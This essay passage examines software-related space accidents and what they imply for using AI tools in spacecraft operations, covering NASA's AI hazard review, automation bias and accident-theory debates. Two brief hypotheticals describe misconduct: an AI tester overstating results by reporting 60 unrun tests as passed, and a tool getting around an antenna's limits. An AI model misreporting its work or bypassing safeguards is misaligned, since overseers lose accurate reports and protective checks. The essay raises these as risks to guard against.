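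AI also makes changes easier to write, so Feynman's advice to limit their number may become harder to follow. If programmers produce twice as many changes, verifiers need twice the capacity to check them equally well. A project that uses AI to speed up programming should plan to use some of the time saved for checking.

### NASA's AI-assisted hazard review

NASA has already used AI to look for patterns in its safety records. In April 2026 NASA published *Reducing Risk in Software-Driven Hazards Across NASA Programs*, which describes how it used generative AI to extract every hazard involving software from a database shared by several programmes. These included the Orion crew capsule, the Space Launch System (SLS) rocket and the planned Gateway station. The review lists ten common types of hazard:

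1. Wrong outputs from flight computers
2. Wrong position or attitude data from navigation units
3. Wrong rates of turn from gyroscopes
4. Lost or corrupted outputs from flight computers
5. Lost or corrupted guidance and navigation data
6. Commands that go to the wrong device or at the wrong time
7. Mistakes in requirements, design or code
8. Failures of the barriers between programs on the same computer
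9. Wrong or corrupted configuration files
10. Failures shared by backup units that run the same software

The list is sensible, and NASA uses it to suggest where assurance staff should concentrate, for example on fault handling and the timing of commands. But the categories overlap, and the loss of Ariane 5 would fit at least the second, seventh and tenth. The database also records what engineers feared might happen rather than what happened, so a common entry is not necessarily a common cause of accidents.

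NASA does not say how accurate the AI was. The article gives no rate of missed or misclassified records and describes no check of the AI's results against the original records. It also does not name the model or give the number of hazards, either in total or for each category. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the AI found every software hazard, or how much more common the first category is than the tenth.

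Missed hazards are the greater concern, because a person reading the results can notice a hazard that does not belong but not one that is missing. Engineers could limit this risk by checking a random sample of the hazards the AI rejected. For example, if the AI selected 800 of 2,000 hazards in the database, engineers could read 300 of the 1,200 it rejected. If none of the 300 involved software, the share of all rejected hazards that did would probably be below 1%, or fewer than 12 hazards.

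The article appears to misdefine "I-loads", under configuration files, as "moment of inertia", a measure of how hard it is to change an object's rotation. On the Shuttle, the term meant initialization loads, the values that adapted general-purpose software to a particular mission. The National Research Council lists ascent and descent profiles, wind data and payload mass among them. Picka and Glenn, in *Space Shuttle Ascent Flight Design Process*, put the number of I-loads at about 10,050 for a single mission.

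The broader meaning is still in use. *Space Launch System Day of Launch Loads for Artemis I* describes a "Day of Launch I-Load Update" that sends the rocket its first-stage trajectory. SLS is one of the programmes in the hazard review, so the narrower explanation is very probably a mistake. An assurance engineer who relied on it might check the vehicle's mass figures and overlook the trajectory.

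The article doesn't show whether a person or an AI made this mistake. Engineers commonly use *I* for moment of inertia, so either could have guessed wrongly. Either way, a reviewer who knew the Shuttle's software would probably have caught it.

### Trusting automated advice too much

Experiments from long before language models show that people check less when they use automated aids. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though they had other instruments they knew were reliable.

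Professionals can make the same mistake. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down even though the other instruments showed it was running normally.

These aids were much simpler than today's AI, so the percentages do not apply to it. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors for people to miss, but it also gives them less reason to check. A language model can explain its advice, which helps reviewers if the explanation is correct but may mislead them if it is wrong.

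An AI tool's report could also overstate results. Suppose an AI tester reports that a spacecraft passed all 200 abort tests, but 60 of them never started. A reviewer who read only the report would have too much confidence in the software.

A project can guard against this by having reviewers form their own view before they read the AI's, and by keeping the evidence separate from the AI's account of it, as Jain and Linares did in their docking study. For the abort tests, the verifiers should open the original log, count the tests that ran and repeat some of them.

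## How much two accidents can prove

The argument from Challenger and Ariane 5 to AI tools has four premises:

1. The two losses had general causes, beyond a bad seal and an oversized number.
2. The same causes recur in other space projects.
3. AI tools are exposed to them.
4. The remedies that would have helped then would also help with AI tools, at an acceptable cost.

The two accidents are direct evidence only for the first premise, and even there hindsight can mislead.

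### Hindsight

After a disaster, governments often appoint a committee to find out how it happened and whether anyone could have prevented it, as van der Voort and de Bruijn (2009) note in *Learning from Disasters*. Because the committee's members already know the outcome, it looks more predictable to them than it was.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people the same short account of a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those he had told of the British victory gave it 57%.

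One way to guard against hindsight is to look at what people said or planned before the loss. The Challenger evidence is strong by this standard, because Boisjoly warned six months earlier that a field joint could fail and kill the crew. Nobody predicted the overflow on Ariane 5, but the project had originally planned to put real inertial units in its simulated flights, so the inquiry board did not invent that test afterwards. The earlier plan matters because, as Nancy Leveson points out in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, anyone can think of a test that would have caught a known error. It is much harder to show that engineers would have chosen that test in advance.

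The evidence about management is weaker for Ariane 5 than for Challenger. The Rogers Commission questioned the people who had made the launch decision. Leveson notes that the Ariane report contains almost nothing about who was responsible for safety, and no explanation of why the partners left the trajectory out of the specification. The Ariane 5 loss is therefore good evidence about reuse, backups and testing, but poor evidence about how an organisation's culture leads to accidents.

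### Four more accidents

Leveson compared Ariane 5 with four other accidents, all from 1998 and 1999, in which software played a part.

SOHO, a NASA and ESA spacecraft that observes the Sun, had finished its two-year main mission when controllers lost contact on 25 June 1998. The operations team had changed its procedures to reduce costs and lose less observing time. The person who modified one procedure left out a command to switch an automatic function back on. While trying to recover from the resulting trouble, controllers turned off the wrong gyroscope. Restoring communication took four months.

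On 30 April 1999 a Titan IV rocket left Milstar, a US military communications satellite, in a useless orbit. An engineer had entered one constant incorrectly in the software of the rocket's Centaur upper stage, so the stage treated its roll rate as zero, lost control and used up the fuel for its small thrusters. The constant belonged to a filter that the mission did not need but the project had kept for consistency.

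Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere too low on 23 September 1999 because a program on the ground had calculated the effect of its thrusters in English units instead of metric ones. The programmers had reused code from an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, and replaced an equation to suit a different thruster. According to the developers, the old equation included the conversion factor of 4.45, but in a form the new team did not recognise.

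NASA lost Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 and never confirmed the cause. Most likely, the sensors on the landing legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software treated it as a touchdown. The software would then have shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground, and the lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

Several factors appear repeatedly in Leveson's account:

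| Factor | Accidents |
|---|---|
| Engineers reused or changed software without analysing the effects properly | Ariane 5, SOHO, Mars Climate Orbiter |
| A function was unnecessary, or ran when the mission did not need it | Ariane 5, SOHO, Titan, Mars Polar Lander |
| Tests differed from the real flight in an important way | All five |
| Warning signs appeared, but nobody followed them up properly | SOHO, Titan, Mars Climate Orbiter |

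Such factors combined in the Titan case. Independent checkers had tested the software using default values instead of the constants meant for the flight. Before launch, an engineer at the pad noticed that the roll rate looked wrong and left a voicemail for the developers in Denver, but they never spoke to her directly. The office in charge had cut its monitoring of software development by half since 1994, partly because the software was mature and had caused no problems.

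Leveson also found complacency in all five accidents. This finding is harder to assess, because almost any decision that precedes a loss can look complacent afterwards.

### The missions that did not fail

Leveson's study covers only accidents. To learn whether a factor makes accidents more likely, researchers also need to know how common it is among missions that succeed.

Suppose complacency had no effect on the risk of an accident. If 90% of all space projects were complacent, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding complacency in all five accidents. If only 30% were, the chance would be about 1 in 400. The five accidents could therefore be strong evidence that complacency raises the risk, or almost none, depending on how common it is across all projects. Engineers had a similar problem with the O-rings, where the effect of temperature became clear only when someone included the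 undamaged flights.

The Shuttle routinely flew with known problems. It had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, for just over 4,000 critical parts, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). It completed 133 of its 135 flights, so a waiver alone is weak evidence that the next flight will fail. The O-ring waiver was dangerous because the argument for it was poor.

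Reuse often works too. NASA's Phoenix lander used a spacecraft closely related to Mars Polar Lander and landed safely in 2008, after engineers spent years looking for design faults.

Ariane 5's own record is useful because it includes every launch, not just those that somebody chose to study. The rocket flew 117 times between 1996 and 2023, and 112 of those flights were full successes by the usual count. The other five were:

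| Date | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 1996 | Rocket lost | Number too large for its storage in both inertial units |
| 30 October 1997 | Orbit too low | Unexpected roll led to an early engine shutdown |
| 12 July 2001 | Orbit too low | Upper stage produced too little thrust |
| 11 December 2002 | Rocket lost | Nozzle problem on a new version of the main engine |
| 25 January 2018 | Wrong orbit | Wrong direction entered in both inertial units |

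*Ariane 5* (2023), a history by the French space agency CNES, counts the 1997 flight as a success despite its anomalies. It lists 82 successes in a row before the 2018 flight.

In the 2018 failure, as in the first one, a value that had worked before was wrong for a new flight, both inertial units shared the error, and the checks missed it. Engineers had to enter the direction the rocket would head to align the units. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) explains that this mission needed 70 degrees, but both units received 90 degrees, the usual value for similar missions. The rocket flew 20 degrees too far south from the start. A simulator test before each launch checked most of the mission's settings but could not verify a few. The satellites eventually reached their planned orbits using their own engines.

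This supports the second premise but also limits it. Three of the five failures were mainly due to propulsion problems, and Ariane 5 usually flew well with familiar designs and settings. Reuse under new conditions can cause failure, but failure is not a common result of reuse.

Studying errors before they cause accidents is another way to avoid the selection problem. Leveson cites Robyn Lutz's study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially dangerous errors came most often from requirements that did not match what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to other equipment. Both problems also contributed to the loss of Ariane 5.

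### Whether good organisations can prevent accidents

Even if the causes recur, the remedies may not be enough. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a problem in one part spreads to others before people can contain it. Perrow argued that people should not build a system with both properties if an accident would be catastrophic.

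He also thought that safety equipment could make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson gives a software example from a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions.

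Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied "high-reliability organisations" that did dangerous work with few accidents. Their examples included US air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers in peacetime. They did not assume that people were always rational. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), explains their view that "properly designed and managed" organisations can compensate for human weaknesses.

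Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993):

| Subject | High-reliability researchers | Perrow's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Good design and management can prevent them | They are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Priorities | Leaders can put safety first | Safety competes with other goals |
| Backups | They can make a reliable system from unreliable parts | They add complexity and encourage people to take risks |
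| Authority | People close to a danger should be able to act | Complexity requires local decisions, but tight coupling requires central control |
| Training | Practice and simulation maintain reliability | Nobody can train for a danger they have not imagined |
| Learning | People learn from accidents and near misses | Blame and poor reporting get in the way |

Sagan then tested the theories on the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, although the absence of an accidental war seemed to favour the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record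 better.

Dulac and colleagues argue that the two sides described different kinds of systems. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, which leaves time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing. These systems are therefore loosely coupled, and their safety does not refute Perrow. But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he treated backups as almost the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling.

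The Ariane 5 loss supports their view. The rocket was very tightly coupled, but switching off the alignment software at lift-off would have prevented the loss and made the flight simpler. Challenger's engineers foresaw its accident, so it is a poor example of an unforeseeable one.

For AI tools, the most useful point in this debate is that operators can often choose how tightly to couple them. A tool that drafts tomorrow's commands leaves time for checks, while one that sends each command immediately does not. On the aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing, but not order one to go ahead. Where waiting is safe, an operator could similarly let an AI tool hold suspicious commands but not send any.

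### The case against caution

Some engineers learn faster by flying and accepting losses. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first three launches. On the third, in August 2008, the first stage's engine kept producing a little thrust after shutdown, and the stage hit the second stage just after they separated. The thrust was too small to notice in ground tests at sea-level air pressure. SpaceX lengthened the wait before separation and reached orbit eight weeks later.

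This approach works well when nobody is on board, the company can afford the loss, and engineers receive enough data to find the cause. Falcon 1's next flight carried only a dummy payload. Ariane 5's first launch was also a test flight, but it carried four scientific satellites, and nearly 17 months passed before the second launch. Test flights are best for finding problems that ground tests cannot reveal, and engineers could have found Ariane 5's error much more cheaply on the ground.

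Learning from failure is also a slow way to find rare software mistakes. The Titan programme based its risk analysis on problems from previous launches. It rated the process for producing software constants as low risk because it had never caused trouble. One of those constants later ruined the Milstar launch.

Caution can also mean missing a mission's only chance. In early 2025 NASA learned that its Swift space telescope was falling towards Earth faster than expected, because solar activity had expanded the upper atmosphere. *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure* (Foust, 2026) describes how Katalyst Space Technologies quickly built a spacecraft called Link to raise Swift's orbit. Link launched in early July 2026 but soon lost the use of two of its three reaction wheels. The company's chief executive, Ghonhee Lee, said the first had failed because electronics overheated.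 An interaction between the flight software, the guidance system and the hardware had caused the heating, in conditions that ground tests had not covered. Engineers regained control, but only by using propellant that Link needed for the rescue. NASA and Katalyst abandoned the attempt on 19 August.

The attempt was still reasonable. Suppose the hurried mission had a 40% chance of success, and another year of testing would have raised it to 80%. If Swift burned up during that year, the better-tested mission would have had no chance. The same argument could justify using a barely tested AI tool to save an uncrewed spacecraft that would otherwise be lost, but not trying it on a healthy one that might work for years without it.

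A further objection is that people are fallible too, so an AI tool should not have to be perfect. NASA's investigation of a damaged antenna at Goldstone, California, shows how badly a human team can go wrong. The 70-metre dish communicates with distant spacecraft and was tracking the Juno probe at Jupiter on 16 September 2025. NASA (2026) gives this sequence:

1. An electrical fault the day before made the control system misreport how far the antenna had turned. Nobody noticed.
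2. The antenna repeatedly reached its rotation limits and stopped.
3. While looking for the cause, operators accidentally bypassed safeguards in the software and hardware, and the antenna turned too far.
4. The last mechanical safeguard did not work, because an earlier incident that nobody had documented had damaged it.
5. The movement broke water pipes. Operators saw the flooding and tried to put the antenna in its storage position, which turned it even further.

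The Deep Space Network antenna mishap flooded the base with more than 750,000 litres of water, and NASA put the damage at $4.1–4.6 million. *Deep Space Network antenna mishap blamed on poor training and procedures* (Foust, 2026) reports that investigators criticised a reliance on "personal heroics". Staff worked long hours, did jobs they were not qualified for and skipped tests that would have kept the antenna out of service. The investigators thought the damage would probably not have happened if staff had been more willing to leave the antenna broken for a while.

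High demand for the network created pressure to keep going. Demand exceeds capacity by up to 40% at times, according to a 2023 audit cited by Rabie (2026) in *Human Error Caused a $4.1 Million Mishap at NASA's Deep Space Network*. But the attempt to save time put the antenna out of service about 11 months before a planned upgrade that will keep it offline until October 2028.

An AI tool would not have been tired, and it might have followed the procedures more closely. But it would have received the same false reading, and a tool told to keep the antenna running might have found a way around the limits. A working mechanical safeguard would have protected the antenna in either case. A fair comparison would therefore be between the same team with and without an AI tool, given equally good safeguards.

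The Goldstone investigation has the same weakness as other accident studies. NASA says the cultural problems at Goldstone did not exist at the network's sites in Spain and Australia, which have similar antennas. Comparing the three sites is better than looking at Goldstone alone, but even if culture made no difference, a single accident would have had a one-in-three chance of happening at Goldstone.

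These objections are strong for some missions and weak for others:

| Mission | If a mistake is recoverable | If a mistake is not recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed | Learning in operation is reasonable, and a few errors may be worth the faster progress | Test on the ground first, unless the spacecraft will be lost without the tool |
| Crewed | Try the tool where the crew has time to notice a mistake and correct it | Require strong evidence in advance, and never plan to learn from a loss |

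The Goldstone antenna belongs with the recoverable cases, although the repairs are expensive. Challenger belongs in the bottom right corner.

### What would count as evidence about AI tools

Measurements of AI tools can support the third premise without an analogy to old accidents. Researchers have measured how an image classifier gets worse on newer pictures and how often different language models make the same mistake. Neither result came from operating a spacecraft, but both show that AI tools can have the weaknesses that destroyed Ariane 5. Gradually accepting errors and misplacing the burden of proof are human mistakes, and people still decide when to use these tools.

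The fourth premise has less evidence, partly because engineers cannot trace learned software to its requirements as they can ordinary code. Researchers could test the premise directly by giving the same tasks to teams with and without an AI tool, and with and without a particular remedy, then counting the dangerous errors that remained.

Such a trial needs difficult cases. Suppose people working alone write a dangerous plan once in 100 attempts, and an AI tool halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 plans from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If they chose situations in which people made dangerous errors 20% of the time, and the tool again halved the rate, about 200 plans from each group would be enough. That result would apply only to difficult situations, so researchers would need to check separately that the tool did not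 introduce new errors into easy ones.

Real incidents could also provide evidence, but only if operators keep detailed records. To trace an incident to an AI tool, investigators would have to show that the tool's output was wrong, that it affected what the spacecraft or its operators did, and that a correct output would have prevented the harm. They would need records of the model version, its instructions, its original answer and any changes people made. A public report of a "software glitch" normally does not establish these points. Even if engineers find the faulty line of code, they may not know whether a person or a language model wrote it. Without such records, a low number of known AI incidents would be weak evidence that the tools are safe.

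Operators should also record the errors they catch and the number of tasks the tool completes without one. These records could weaken or strengthen the case for caution. If a tool stayed accurate when operators moved it to new spacecraft, and reviewers reliably caught faults that researchers planted, some of the checks based on the Ariane 5 loss would be unnecessary for that tool. If errors rose after each move, operators would have evidence for those checks without waiting for a spacecraft to be lost.
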